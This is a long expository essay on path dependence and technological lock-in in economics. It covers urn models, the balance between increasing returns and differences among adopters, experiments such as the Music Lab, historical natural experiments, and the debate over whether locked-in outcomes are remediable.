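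Arthur's results assume that buyers can't wait, that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and that payoffs depend only on past adoptions. The last assumption suits learning better than standards, where buyers care about what others will choose later. Arthur found that rational expectations about those later choices can make lock-in more likely. A belief about which technology will win can come true if enough people act on it, even if there is little evidence for it.

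### Urns and gradual changes in the odds

Arthur's barriers are abrupt because his model has only two types of buyer. In an urn process, the odds can change a little with each adoption. In the basic version, an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the colours stand for technologies, the chance that the next buyer chooses a technology equals that technology's current share of the balls.

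The more red balls there are, the likelier the next one is to be red, so it is natural to expect one colour to take over. The calculation shows otherwise. The probability of any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds is

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

whatever the order of the colours. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so the total probability of getting $k$ reds is $1/(n+1)$. Every number of reds from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. As the urn fills, the share of red settles at a random value, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

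Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), in *Non-Linear Urn Processes*, explain why the share of red balls settles. The chance of adding a red ball equals the share already there, so each addition leaves the share unchanged on average. Each addition also has less effect as the urn fills. The tenth ball can change the share by several percentage points, but the ten-thousandth can change it by at most a hundredth of a percentage point.

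The early draws almost entirely decide the final shares, but the probability that either colour ends up with a complete monopoly is zero. One colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls in a fifth of all histories, and with more than 99% in a fiftieth. The process also has no particular share that it tends towards. If somebody added a bucket of red balls to the urn, the share of red would jump and would not tend to fall back.

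For monopoly, popularity has to raise a technology's chance of winning the next buyer by more than it does in the basic urn. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the next buyer chooses A when A's share is $x$. With $n$ balls in the urn, the expected change in the share is

$$\frac{f(x) - x}{n+1}.$$

The share tends to rise when $f(x)$ is above $x$ and to fall when it is below. It can settle only at a fixed point, where $f(x^*) = x^*$. Close to a fixed point,

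$$f(x) - x \approx \bigl(f'(x^*) - 1\bigr)(x - x^*).$$

A share that strays from $x^*$ tends to come back if the slope $f'(x^*)$ is less than 1, and to move further away if the slope is more than 1.

Take the function

$$f(x) = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}.$$

Its fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. Its slope is

$$f'(x) = \frac{2x(1-x)}{\bigl(x^2 + (1-x)^2\bigr)^2},$$

which is 0 at both ends and 2 in the middle. An even split is therefore unstable, while both monopolies are stable. Starting with one ball of each colour, the first addition brings the leading colour's share to two-thirds, and the next ball then matches it with probability 80%, compared with 67% in the basic urn. At a share of 90%, the leader wins 98.8% of new buyers. Dosi and Kaniovski (1994), in *On "Badly Behaved" Dynamics*, explain that the share has no chance of settling at an unstable crossing such as this midpoint, so with probability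 one it goes to 0 or 1.

### An error about the basic urn

Castaldi and Dosi get the basic urn wrong in the appendix to their essay. They describe an urn to which $c$ balls of the drawn colour are added after each draw, and write that whenever $c$ is at least 1, a single colour comes to dominate with probability one and the process can never leave this state. But $c = 1$ is the basic urn, where a colour's share settles at a uniformly distributed value. The original balls also stay in the urn, so the losing colour can always be drawn again.

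Larger values of $c$ produce more lopsided results, but the probability of monopoly is still zero. With one ball of each colour at the start, a colour's final share follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $1/c$. When $c = 10$, one colour ends up with more than 99% in about 64% of histories, which could easily pass for monopoly in a simulation.

The appendix also contradicts the essay's main text. In section 4.3, Castaldi and Dosi correctly say that every share between 0 and 1 is a fixed point of the original urn, and they use the urn as an example of many equally good outcomes. Arthur and colleagues give the uniform result and credit the mathematician George Pólya with proving it in 1931. Dosi's earlier paper with Kaniovski is also consistent with this, since it allows the share to settle anywhere in an interval where $f(x) = x$ throughout.

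The mistake matters in practice because it means treating any positive feedback as enough for monopoly. The condition $c \geq 1$ identifies positive feedback, but whether one technology takes over depends on the shape of $f$, which in the basic urn is $f(x) = x$.

### Outcomes between an even split and monopoly

If one option's growth also adds to its rivals, even slightly, the influence of history can disappear. Arthur and colleagues apply the basic urn model to an industry in which existing firms spin off new ones, each in its parent's region. The regions' shares then depend on early accidents. But if a firm in any region has some chance of spinning off a new one in every other region, the industry always approaches the same geographical pattern.

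Suppose there are two regions and 10% of new firms settle in the one where their parent is not. A region with share $x$ then gets the next firm with probability

$$f(x) = 0.9x + 0.1(1-x) = 0.1 + 0.8x,$$

and the only fixed point is one-half. The approach is extremely slow, however. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews the growth equations for such urns, which imply here that the distance from one-half shrinks in proportion to $n^{-0.2}$. The industry has to become 32 times larger for an early imbalance to halve. A historian who studied it for a few decades could easily mistake this slow convergence for lock-in.

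A market can also settle on a lasting majority and a lasting minority. In one of Franchini's examples, each customer asks three earlier customers what they chose, follows the majority with probability $p$ and otherwise does the opposite. An even split is stable as long as $p$ is no more than 5/6. Above that, the possible long-run shares are

$$\frac12\left(1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{6p-5}{2p-1}}\right).$$

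At $p = 0.9$, one technology ends up with about 85% of the market and the other with 15%, and early events decide which gets which. This is lock-in without monopoly, because people keep buying both technologies but the smaller one can't overtake the larger through ordinary fluctuations. If everyone follows the majority, the smaller one disappears.

Dosi and Kaniovski point out that people may copy a majority either because they are cautious and poorly informed or because they know that widely used technologies have improved more than they can observe directly. Both reasons lead to the same $f$, so adoption figures alone can't show which one applies.

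They also consider buyers who demand more evidence for a product from an unknown company. Suppose that A is such a product, and that buyers ask five users and choose A only if at least four have it. Then $f(x) = 5x^4 - 4x^5$, and the unstable fixed point is at about 87%. Below that share A tends to lose ground, and above it A tends to gain. An unfamiliar technology could therefore hold 80% of a market and still be on course to disappear, even if nothing is wrong with it. Real buyers would probably become less suspicious of a product that most people used, which would lower the threshold.

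Feedback can change direction as a technology spreads. Some people avoid a product that hardly anyone uses but also dislike owning what everyone else has. In another of Dosi and Kaniovski's examples, buyers choose A only if its share among the people they ask is neither too small nor too large. A may then disappear or settle at a stable share somewhat above one-half. We can therefore infer little about the final outcome from strong feedback early in a technology's growth.

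### Feedback against differences among buyers

*Adopter heterogeneity* means differences in needs, tastes or skills that lead users to prefer different technologies. In Arthur's model it is the preference gap of 2, which increasing returns eventually overcome because they keep rising with adoption.

Now suppose the gains from adoption do run out. Each earlier adopter still adds 0.1 to a technology's payoff, but the total benefit from adoption can't exceed 1.5. Even if everybody has bought A and nobody has bought B, an S-buyer gains 1.5 by joining the crowd and loses 2 by giving up B, so nobody ever switches from the technology they prefer. The lead changes at random, and over time each technology's share approaches one-half. There would be no lock-in even if an engineer documented rapid learning in both technologies.

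Raising the cap to 3 changes little, even though 3 is more than the preference gap. Once B has ten adopters, its benefit is 1, so A's can be at most 2 higher. Lock-in is possible only if one technology gets 21 adopters ahead while the other still has fewer than ten, which happens in about one history in 740. In nearly all the others, both technologies reach the cap before either gets far enough ahead. Arthur noted in 1983 that technologies can share a market when the benefits of learning level off.

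In *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence*, Bassanini and Dosi (1998) prove that unbounded increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for monopoly, even if nothing in the surrounding environment changes. They argue that other economists have drawn too general a lesson from Arthur's model of industrial location. In *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters*, Arthur concluded from that model that an industry would gather in a single region with probability one if the benefits of being near other firms had no upper limit.

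Monopoly can be certain even without unbounded returns. If the preference gap is 2, as before, and the more popular technology carries a fixed bonus of 3, the first buyer chooses according to taste. Everyone after that chooses the same technology, because the bonus outweighs any contrary preference.

That they are insufficient is less obvious. Suppose a technology with $n$ users gives each new buyer a benefit of $\beta \ln n$, which grows without limit but ever more slowly. A's advantage over B is then

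$$\beta \ln n_A - \beta \ln n_B = \beta \ln\frac{n_A}{n_B}.$$

This depends only on the ratio of users, so a market split 60,000 to 40,000 gives A no more advantage than one split 60 to 40. Suppose also that buyers' tastes for B over A follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, whose width depends on a number $\sigma$. The probability that the next buyer chooses A works out as

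$$f(x) = \frac{x^k}{x^k + (1-x)^k}, \qquad k = \frac{\beta}{\sigma}.$$

The exponent $k$ is the strength of the returns divided by the spread of tastes, and also the slope of $f$ at one-half. When $k = 2$, $f$ is the function that led to monopoly earlier, and when $k = 1$, it is that of the basic urn. When $k$ is below 1, an even split is stable, even though the returns are unbounded. For example, if $k = 0.8$ and A has 60% of users, it wins only 58% of new buyers, so its lead gradually shrinks.

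*Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Role of Convergence* (Bassanini and Dosi, 1999) likewise states the general result that the long-run outcome depends on how strong increasing returns are relative to how much adopters differ. *Heterogeneity vs. externalities in technological competition* (Dalle, 1997) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model, in which people can influence only their neighbours. That model has a phase transition, meaning that a small change in the balance between increasing returns and adopter differences can abruptly change the whole pattern of adoption. In the example above, the abrupt change happens at $k = 1$.

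Arthur's result holds only if returns increase linearly and heterogeneity is, in a sense, small, according to a later version of Bassanini and Dosi's work quoted at length in Cantner and Vannuccini's *Innovation and Lock-in* (2016). With exactly two types of buyer and linear returns, a larger gap between each buyer's favourite and the alternative only delays lock-in, but the delay grows roughly with the square of the gap. If each type preferred its favourite by 20 instead of 2, lock-in would take 40,401 buyers on average, and many products would be obsolete before then.

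Cotton spinning is an example of lasting differences among users. According to Arthur, ring-frames worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades, while mules were less efficient but could handle more grades. Manufacturers had access to different grades, and the two machines shared the market until the 1920s. The differences among manufacturers came from the cotton they could get, so wider use of ring-frames would not by itself have removed those differences.

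### Why stable sharing is rare

Even if competing technologies can share a market under increasing returns, Bassanini and Dosi observe that they seldom settle into stable shares. Usually one gains a near-monopoly, or they keep overtaking each other. Bassanini and Dosi's explanation is that a market can approach monopoly faster than it can approach any division in which both technologies survive.

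The function with exponent $k$ shows how large the difference can be. When $k = 2$, the losing technology soon stops finding buyers. If it stays at 50 users, its share falls from 5% to 0.5% as the market grows from 1,000 users to 10,000. When $k = 0.8$, the market moves towards an even split, but the same tenfold growth only reduces a lead of ten percentage points to about six. In a shared market, people also keep buying both technologies, so chance continues to disturb their shares.

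Bassanini and Dosi conclude that the environment usually changes before a market can settle into stable sharing. We should therefore expect stable monopolies to be more common than stable divisions in industries with increasing returns and fast technical change. Counting only settled markets also exaggerates how often feedback leads to monopoly, because many markets that are moving towards a stable division never reach it. Two technologies that share a market today may be close to a lasting division, or they may be early in a contest that one of them will win.

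The boundaries of the market matter too. France uses AZERTY typewriter keyboards and the United States uses QWERTY, but the VHS video format beat Betamax in every country. Bassanini and Dosi attribute such contrasts to how large the benefits that cross borders are relative to those that stay within a country. When most of the benefit is national, each country can lock in to a different standard, and worldwide figures would look as if the standards were stably sharing one market.

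Monopoly can also arise without adoption feedback. Cantner and Vannuccini simulate five technologies whose unit costs never change. Each one's share grows at a rate proportional to its cost advantage over the average. The cheapest has almost the whole market shortly after period 100, and it would have won from any starting share above zero. They also simulate technologies that improve as they compete. If those with small shares improve faster, the movement towards monopoly can reverse.

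### A checklist of conditions for lock-in

Lock-in is likely to the extent that the following conditions hold.

1. **The benefits of adoption are still growing.** If both technologies have already exhausted their learning, or have all the users they need to be fully useful, a lead no longer gives either one an advantage.
2. **The leader's advantage can exceed the preferences against it.** The comparison is between what a buyer gains by joining the majority and what that buyer loses by giving up a favourite. In Arthur's model with a cap of 1.5, the gain was never large enough.
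3. **Few buyers have strong reasons to choose the rival.** An average preference gap can be misleading, because a small group with unusual needs may keep a technology alive indefinitely.
4. **The leader attracts more than its present share of new buyers.** A technology with 60% of users and 69% of new sales is pulling away. One with 60% of users and 58% of new sales is slipping back. If the market has already settled into a majority and a minority, the sign of lock-in is that the leader recovers after losing some of its share.
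5. **The contest lasts long enough.** Analysts should compare the number of purchases needed for lock-in with the number likely before the product becomes obsolete.
6. **Buyers affect each other across the whole market.** If they mainly need to match people in their own country or trade, lock-in may occur separately in each one.
7. **No strong new competitor is likely to arrive.** Cantner and Vannuccini cite the economist Ulrich Witt's objection that urn models start from an empty market, whereas most new technologies have to challenge an established one. If a newcomer can win over a critical mass of users, it may displace a technology that had beaten all its original rivals.

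The fourth condition is usually the easiest to check, because it requires only sales figures and an estimate of the installed base. The comparison should cover several years, since a discount or temporary shortage can distort a single year's sales. It also helps to separate buyers who already own one of the technologies from those who own neither, because repeat purchases may reflect switching costs more than the appeal of a larger group of users.

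## Testing whether a different history would have ended differently

The direct way to test whether an early event decided an outcome would be to rerun history without it, which social scientists can almost never do. Castaldi and Dosi observe that even Darwin had an easier task, because he could compare a few short, independent branches of one evolutionary process. Someone studying a country's electricity grid usually has only one case.

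More data about that single case may not help at all. Take a market with no feedback. Red has a hidden appeal $p$, equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and every buyer chooses red with probability $p$, whatever earlier buyers did. The probability of any particular sequence of $n$ purchases, $k$ of them red, is

$$\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp = \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

which is exactly the formula for the basic urn. An analyst with a complete record of a million purchases could not tell whether red owed its share to early luck or to its appeal. A second market would help immediately. If red's appeal is the same in both markets, its share settles at the same value in each, but two urns settle at unrelated values, on average a third of the market apart. Researchers therefore have to find a second history, create one or simulate one.

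The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would stay the same if evolution ran twice. Castaldi and Dosi ask the same question about economies. They say a second run would, unsurprisingly, very likely change which people and firms succeeded. It is harder to say whether the whole system would settle on different technologies and institutions.

### Running the same market eight times

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several histories of one small market, now usually called the Music Lab. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. In each of the two experiments, the website randomly assigned the others to eight separate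 "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

The participants who saw no download counts supplied a measure of quality, namely a song's market share when people chose independently. This is quality only in the sense of appeal to that audience. For each song $i$, with market share $m_{ij}$ in world $j$, the researchers measured unpredictability as the average gap between pairs of worlds:

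$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{ij}-m_{ik}\right|.$$

Two groups will differ a little even if nobody influences anybody, so the researchers split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and averaged the differences between the halves for comparison. The eight worlds with download counts, compared in all 28 possible pairs, differed by significantly more.

Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds of both experiments, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people choosing independently. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second listed them by number of downloads, which made popularity harder to ignore, and both inequality and unpredictability rose.

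Quality still limited what could happen. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Market share was hardest to predict for the best songs, because they could be modest or enormous successes, while rank was hardest to predict for middling songs. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with participants whose backgrounds and tastes were quite different.

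Within any one world, listeners agreed enough that the hits would have looked predictable afterwards. Salganik and colleagues conjecture that experts still fail to pick hits in advance because, when people influence each other, the market doesn't just add up the preferences they already had. If they are right, there is a limit to how well anyone can predict the outcome, however much they know about the songs and the listeners. They expected social influence to be stronger outside the experiment, where there is advertising and people talk to each other. But the experiment ended after a limited number of downloads, so it didn't show whether the differences between worlds would have lasted.

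### Whether early luck lasts

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) reanalyzed the Music Lab data to test this. He divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and compared the song ranking in each half with the songs' ranking by quality. His benchmark was the correlation expected in samples of the same size if people chose independently.

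| Correlation with quality | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, average of the eight worlds | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Experiment 1, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2, average of the eight worlds | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Experiment 2, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.75 |

In the first experiment, the early mistakes had almost disappeared by the second half. He thinks early listeners had too many songs to try and missed some of the best, while later ones could start with the popular songs, which were mostly good. He says the correction was nearly complete in the second experiment too, but the evidence there is weaker because a gap of 0.09 remained and one world had moved further from the quality ranking.

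His test also compares the songs' ranks, whereas the original measure compared their market shares. If the best song gets 10% of downloads in one world and 25% in another, history has affected its success without affecting its rank. He doesn't dispute that kind of unpredictability.

A harsher test is to give people false information. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking partway through, so that the top song appeared with the bottom song's download count and vice versa. Among 12,207 participants, most songs' false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt re-examined the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse song, and found that its advantage was shrinking in every pair. In the most extreme pair, the better song was already ahead among later participants, by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the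 other. A false count can evidently bring a song many extra downloads, but not enough to keep it in the lead.

He then ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people and seven choices between two options, including wallpaper patterns and film stars as imaginary candidates for president. The less appealing option started with a false lead of about 93%. The other option still gained a stable majority in all seven cases. In a separate condition, participants could see only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, so many saw only one option. There, the less appealing option kept its majority in two of the seven cases.

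Van de Rijt concludes from this that people usually get locked in to an inferior option because something keeps them from trying the alternatives, and rarely because of imitation alone. He excludes technologies with increasing returns, so his results are poor evidence about products such as telephones.

Political opinions gave the opposite result. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, asked 4,581 Democrats and Republicans about unfamiliar issues, again in parallel worlds. Each of the two experiments had ten worlds, and in eight of them people could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement. On 13 of the 20 issues in the first experiment, which party supported the statement more depended on the world. When two of these worlds were compared on the same issue, the parties had swapped sides 49% of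 the time, about as often as would be expected by chance.

The positions of the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with those of later participants, while the parties' positions in the worlds without influence correlated at only 0.18 with the outcome. But the researchers had chosen issues on which people had few settled views, coloured each statement red or blue, and asked people to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". The results therefore show how arbitrary a new party division can be, but they don't show that any existing one is.

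### How large the influence has to be

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, explain why some of these experiments corrected themselves and others didn't. Let A be the less appealing of two options. When the two are equally popular, let $d$ be the amount by which B's chance of being the next choice exceeds A's. A's chance is then $(1-d)/2$. Let $M$ be the jump in A's chance as it goes from just behind to just ahead. Half of that jump lies above the midpoint, so once A is barely ahead, its chance is

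$$\frac{1-d}{2} + \frac{M}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{M-d}{2}.$$

If $M$ is greater than $d$, this is more than one-half, and a small accidental lead can sustain itself. For example, if $d = 0.1$ and $M = 0.3$, A wins 60% of new choices once it is ahead. If larger leads persuade nobody else, its share settles at around 60%, which is a lasting majority but far from a monopoly.

They tested this on 57 questions from three experiments: van de Rijt's, Macy's and one using trivia. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one run for 27 of the 28 questions where the jump $M$ exceeded the difference in appeal $d$, but for only 5 of the other 29. In Macy's experiment, participants learned which party was ahead but not by how much, so a tiny lead was as persuasive as a large one. In van de Rijt's, the questions with a large jump also happened to have a large difference in appeal. Some of the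 trivia runs ended after only 100 people, so their majorities could still have reversed, but the pattern is strong and reconciles results that had seemed to conflict.

The rule is useful outside the laboratory because it requires data only from around the time one product overtakes another. If a product's sales barely change when it moves from second place to first, popularity alone is unlikely to keep an inferior product of that kind in the lead.

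### Giving strangers a lucky start

Outside the laboratory, success is hard to interpret because it may come from luck, from people following a crowd, or from quality that only gradually becomes visible (Healy 2014, *success breeds success up to a point*). To avoid this problem, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014, *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*) gave out early successes at random on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org.

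On Kickstarter, the researchers made no donation, one donation or four donations to projects that had not yet received any. Projects given four later collected 8.16 times as many donations as those given none and 1.91 times as many as those given one, though the difference between one and four was not statistically significant. A lucky start therefore brought in many more later donations, but the researchers found no effect on how many projects reached their funding goal.

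A later replication with petitions, *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, found that more initial signatures led to more later ones, but the effect was small. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* describes a larger effect in a European grant competition, where people who scored just above the funding threshold later won research money at roughly twice the rate of those just below it. Applicants this close to the threshold should be nearly equal in ability, so this is good evidence that winning helped. It doesn't show that science as a whole would have taken a different direction if other people had won.

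### Towns that outlived the river trade

Geography provides natural experiments on a larger scale. In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied places in the United States where falls or rapids blocked river traffic. At these portage sites, people unloaded boats and carried the goods overland to the next navigable stretch. Traders settled there, and some of the falls later powered early factories. Richmond, Virginia, is one such site, on the James River. Railways and other sources of power removed these advantages long ago, but the sites still influence where people live.

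The study compares two explanations. Under the first, a town's streets and buildings are sunk costs, money their owners have already spent and can't recover. People stay while the buildings last, but each additional resident adds to the crowding and makes the town less attractive to others, so its advantage fades. Under the second, additional residents make the town more useful to others, and it can sustain its size after everything the founders built has gone. An earlier version of the study, *Portage*, described the sites' importance as increasing as well as continuing, which old buildings alone can't easily explain.

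Because falls don't move, traders with the same rivers and boats would probably have settled in the same places if history were rerun, whatever small accidents occurred. The portage towns are evidence that an advantage can have lasting effects after it disappears, but much weaker evidence that chance determined which places became towns. A different map would probably have required a large change, such as railways arriving before the river trade.

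### Cities that came back

Evidence from Japan seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) treated the Allied bombing of the Second World War as an enormous temporary shock to the relative sizes of cities. In the long run, cities largely returned to their former places in the ranking. Davis and Weinstein also examined regional populations from the Stone Age onwards, and concluded that natural advantages determine which regions are densely populated, while increasing returns help determine how much denser they are than the rest.

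The two studies remove different things. In America the advantage of the site disappeared and the town remained. In Japan bombs destroyed much of the town, and the advantages of the site remained. The main theories of city size make different predictions for the two cases:

| Theory | The site's advantage disappears | The city suffers a temporary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Natural advantages determine size | The town shrinks | The city recovers |
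| Growth is random | No particular effect | The loss is permanent on average |
| Increasing returns sustain size | The town may survive | The city recovers unless the loss is too large |

Increasing returns are consistent with both results. Suppose a city's population moves towards 100,000 whenever it is above 50,000, and towards 20,000 whenever it is below. The city recovers if bombing reduces it to 60,000 people, but shrinks to 20,000 if bombing reduces it to 40,000. An observer who saw only the recovery from 60,000 could conclude that any tipping point is below 60,000, but not that there is none. Recovery is therefore strong evidence against purely random growth but only weak evidence against path dependence.

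A model fitted to Hiroshima supports the same point. In *The economic dynamics of city structure*, Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) found that the pattern of activity within the city recovered within five years of the atomic bomb. Their model includes natural differences between districts, commuting, the cost of moving, the benefits of being near other people and firms, and residents' expectations. They attribute the recovery largely to the benefits of proximity. The model also has an alternative equilibrium in which the old centre doesn't recover. If the model is right, increasing returns helped bring back the old pattern quickly, and different expectations could have prevented its return. That alternative outcome exists only in the model, though, and the result depends on how accurately they estimated the benefits of proximity.

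The evidence on the long-term social and economic effects of other bombing campaigns is mixed, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*.

### A long effect or a permanent one

An early advantage can last for centuries and still disappear, as in the example of towns that changed standard about once in a thousand years. Let $g_t$ be the gap in population between places that had an early advantage and otherwise similar places that didn't. A simple description of how it changes is

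$$g_t = g_\infty + (g_0 - g_\infty)\lambda^t,$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The effect of the past is permanent only if the final gap, $g_\infty$, is not zero.

A single measurement can't show whether the gap will close, but measurements at several dates can help. If each century's fall in the gap is a constant fraction of the previous century's, a gap that goes from 100 to 61 to 37 is heading towards zero, while one that goes from 100 to 70 to 61 will level off at about 57. This works only if nothing else is acting on the gap. A new motorway through the old towns, for example, could keep it wide for reasons that have nothing to do with their past.

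### Statistical tests on a single history

Some economists have looked for signs of history dependence in the irregularities of a single series, such as prices or output. At first they looked for chaos. Castaldi and Dosi report some evidence of it in financial prices recorded at short intervals, and hardly any in other economic data.

One common tool is the BDS test, which checks whether similar stretches of data recur more often than they would by chance. Suppose 20% of all pairs of single observations are close to each other. If the observations are independent, about 4% of pairs of two-step stretches should be close at both steps. A figure of 7% would suggest a pattern, but many things can produce one, including ordinary changes in price volatility.

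Castaldi and Dosi give two reasons why these tests are largely inconclusive. Chaos is a special kind of nonlinearity, so failing to find it is little evidence against the other kinds. And a system may stay near one steady state for a long time, producing data that look perfectly linear, before a particular chain of events moves it abruptly to another. Data from before the move might contain no sign that it could happen.

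A more basic problem is that chaos and path dependence are different properties. Under the standard chaotic rule $x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$, starting values of 0.3 and 0.3001 lead to completely different sequences within about fifteen steps. Yet $x$ has the same long-run distribution from almost any starting value, and spends a third of its time below 0.25. The basic urn is strongly path dependent, but its record has the same probabilities as a series of independent purchases with a fixed $p$, so the BDS test has nothing to detect. The test can therefore be positive when there is no path dependence and negative when there is a great deal of it.

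### Good evidence, weak evidence and none

For most technologies nobody can run an experiment, so analysts have to rely on case histories. Castaldi and Dosi favour tracing the sequence of events, identifying what amplified them, and asking what would have happened if one of them had gone differently. They accept that much of this work is qualitative. It is most convincing when the event nearly went the other way and records from the time show how it affected later choices. The danger is that a historian who knows the outcome can find a chain of causes leading to it from almost any earlier event.

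One way to grade evidence of path dependence is to compare its probability if history decided the outcome with its probability if the same technology would have won anyway. Suppose two similar countries adopt a technology with little contact between them. If chance decides between two equally likely winners, the countries end up with different standards half the time. If one standard wins 95% of the time in each country, they differ only 9.5% of the time. A difference is therefore about five times as likely when chance decides, which makes it good evidence that history mattered, provided the countries had similar needs.

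Agreement between the two countries is only weak evidence that a different history would have ended the same way, because they would agree half the time by chance. Agreement among five isolated countries is about 12 times as likely if one standard nearly always wins as it is if each standard has an even chance. Independent inventions of the same device can be informative for the same reason. But if the countries traded with or copied each other, they provide fewer than five independent histories.

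A technology that outlives its original purpose, as QWERTY did, is weak evidence of path dependence, because it may have gained new advantages or be slow to disappear. A nearly even early contest is also weak evidence, unless someone can show that the small lead affected later choices. Popularity and age alone are not evidence, since a winner would have both whether or not early events decided the outcome. For the same reason, Castaldi and Dosi object to evolutionary arguments that treat whatever exists as the best of something and then use that to explain why it exists.

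## Judging whether the outcome is worse and could have been avoided

A path-dependent outcome may be a good one, like driving on the left on Arthur's island. A critic who calls an outcome a mistake has to name a better alternative. Blaming anyone for it also requires showing that people could have reached that alternative at an acceptable cost.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis sort claims of path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A man who parts his hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and be no worse off. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known it would. In their imaginary example, buyers settle on VHS video recorders, and the rival Betamax later improves in ways nobody could have foreseen.

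In the third degree, people end up with the worse option even though somebody knew of a better one and had a workable way to reach it. This would have happened if most buyers had preferred Betamax but each had bought VHS because they didn't know the others agreed with them. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an outcome *remediable*, a term from the economist Oliver Williamson. The outcome still counts as third-degree if the opportunity has since passed.

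The costs of a remedy include the cost of getting people to agree. Suppose 1,000 users would each gain 50 from a new standard and each have to spend 30 on equipment. Together they would be 20,000 better off. If organising the change costs 5,000, the old standard is a remediable mistake. If it costs 25,000, they should keep the old standard, even though they would all prefer to have started with the new one.

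### Who would pay to correct a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that third-degree cases should be rare because a remediable mistake is a business opportunity. They illustrate this with a table of payoffs from Arthur, which they treat as a choice between two industrial sites. At site A, the first ten firms earn 10 each, the next ten earn 11 each, and so on. At site B, the first ten earn 4 each, the next ten 7, and each later group 3 more than the last. Left to themselves, the first firm chooses A and the others follow. But someone who owned all the land at B could pay the early firms to come and recover the money from later ones in rent. If 100 firms are expected, the total earnings at each site are

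$$A: 10\,(10+11+\dots+19) = 1450, \qquad B: 10\,(4+7+\dots+31) = 1750.$$

The owner of B can therefore outbid the owner of A. Liebowitz and Margolis give B's total as 2,090, but that figure includes an eleventh group of ten firms. Leaving that group out reduces B's margin from 640 to 300, so the owner of B still wins. But in a market of 70 firms the two totals would be equal, and in a smaller one the owner of B would lose the bidding.

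The owner of a patent can likewise sell cheaply to early users, and companies can form alliances behind a format. Liebowitz and Margolis's 1998 encyclopedia entry on path dependence adds that if nobody owns the better technology, its future users could sign an agreement to adopt it together. Buyers can also look ahead, as they did when they bought CD players while most music was still on vinyl.

This argument is strong when the better option has a single owner who can forecast demand, borrow money and charge later users. If fifty people own the land at B, each would rather let the other forty-nine pay the early firms. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owners have more to gain, so they can win even if they cooperate less well than A's owners. This reply is reasonable if both sites have the same kind of ownership, but not if A has one owner and B has fifty.

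### What counts as avoidable

David replied that the third degree is almost empty by definition, because if everyone would be better off after paying all the costs of leaving, rational people would already have left. Its rarity then follows from assuming that people are rational, without any study of actual markets. He also objected that the three degrees grade the final result, whereas path dependence is a property of the process. This objection is sound, because Liebowitz and Margolis count a firm that keeps an old machine until it wears out as first-degree path dependence, even if it would end up with the same equipment whatever machine it had started with.

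Castaldi and Dosi compare this style of argument to that of Dr Pangloss, who insists in Voltaire's *Candide* that everything is for the best. They say that its supporters declare path dependence absent whenever a remedy would cost too much. This is unfair to Liebowitz and Margolis, who say that the first two degrees of path dependence are common. But Castaldi and Dosi are right that anyone who takes a technology's survival as proof that replacing it would cost too much will never find a mistake. The cost of switching has to be estimated from other evidence, such as a trial or the price of new equipment.

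David's most important point is that the cost of escaping lock-in may result from the original choice. Before 2000, companies spent heavily to repair software that couldn't handle dates after 1999. The repairs were worthwhile, and the companies could treat them as productive investment, but some of that money was a delayed cost of earlier decisions.

An error can be avoidable even if nobody knows the right answer at the time. Suppose an industry is about to adopt A, and its rival, B, has a 20% chance of being worth 100 more and an 80% chance of being worth 100 less. A trial costing 5 would show which is better. A is the better choice without the trial, but the trial would let the industry choose B if B is better, so it is worth 20 on average before its cost. Now suppose the industry skips the trial, B turns out to be better, and switching would cost 120. Switching is no longer worthwhile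 because it would cost more than the 100 it gains. Nobody knew at the start that B was better, but running the trial would still have been the right decision.

Even so, there might have been no one willing to pay for the trial. If 100 users shared the benefit equally, each could expect to gain only 0.2 from it, and none would spend 5. The owner of B might pay if users couldn't copy the technology afterwards. A trade association or a government could also pay. David complains that Liebowitz and Margolis leave out Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that need public authority. The lack of a private remedy doesn't show that nothing could have been done, though a public remedy has its own costs.

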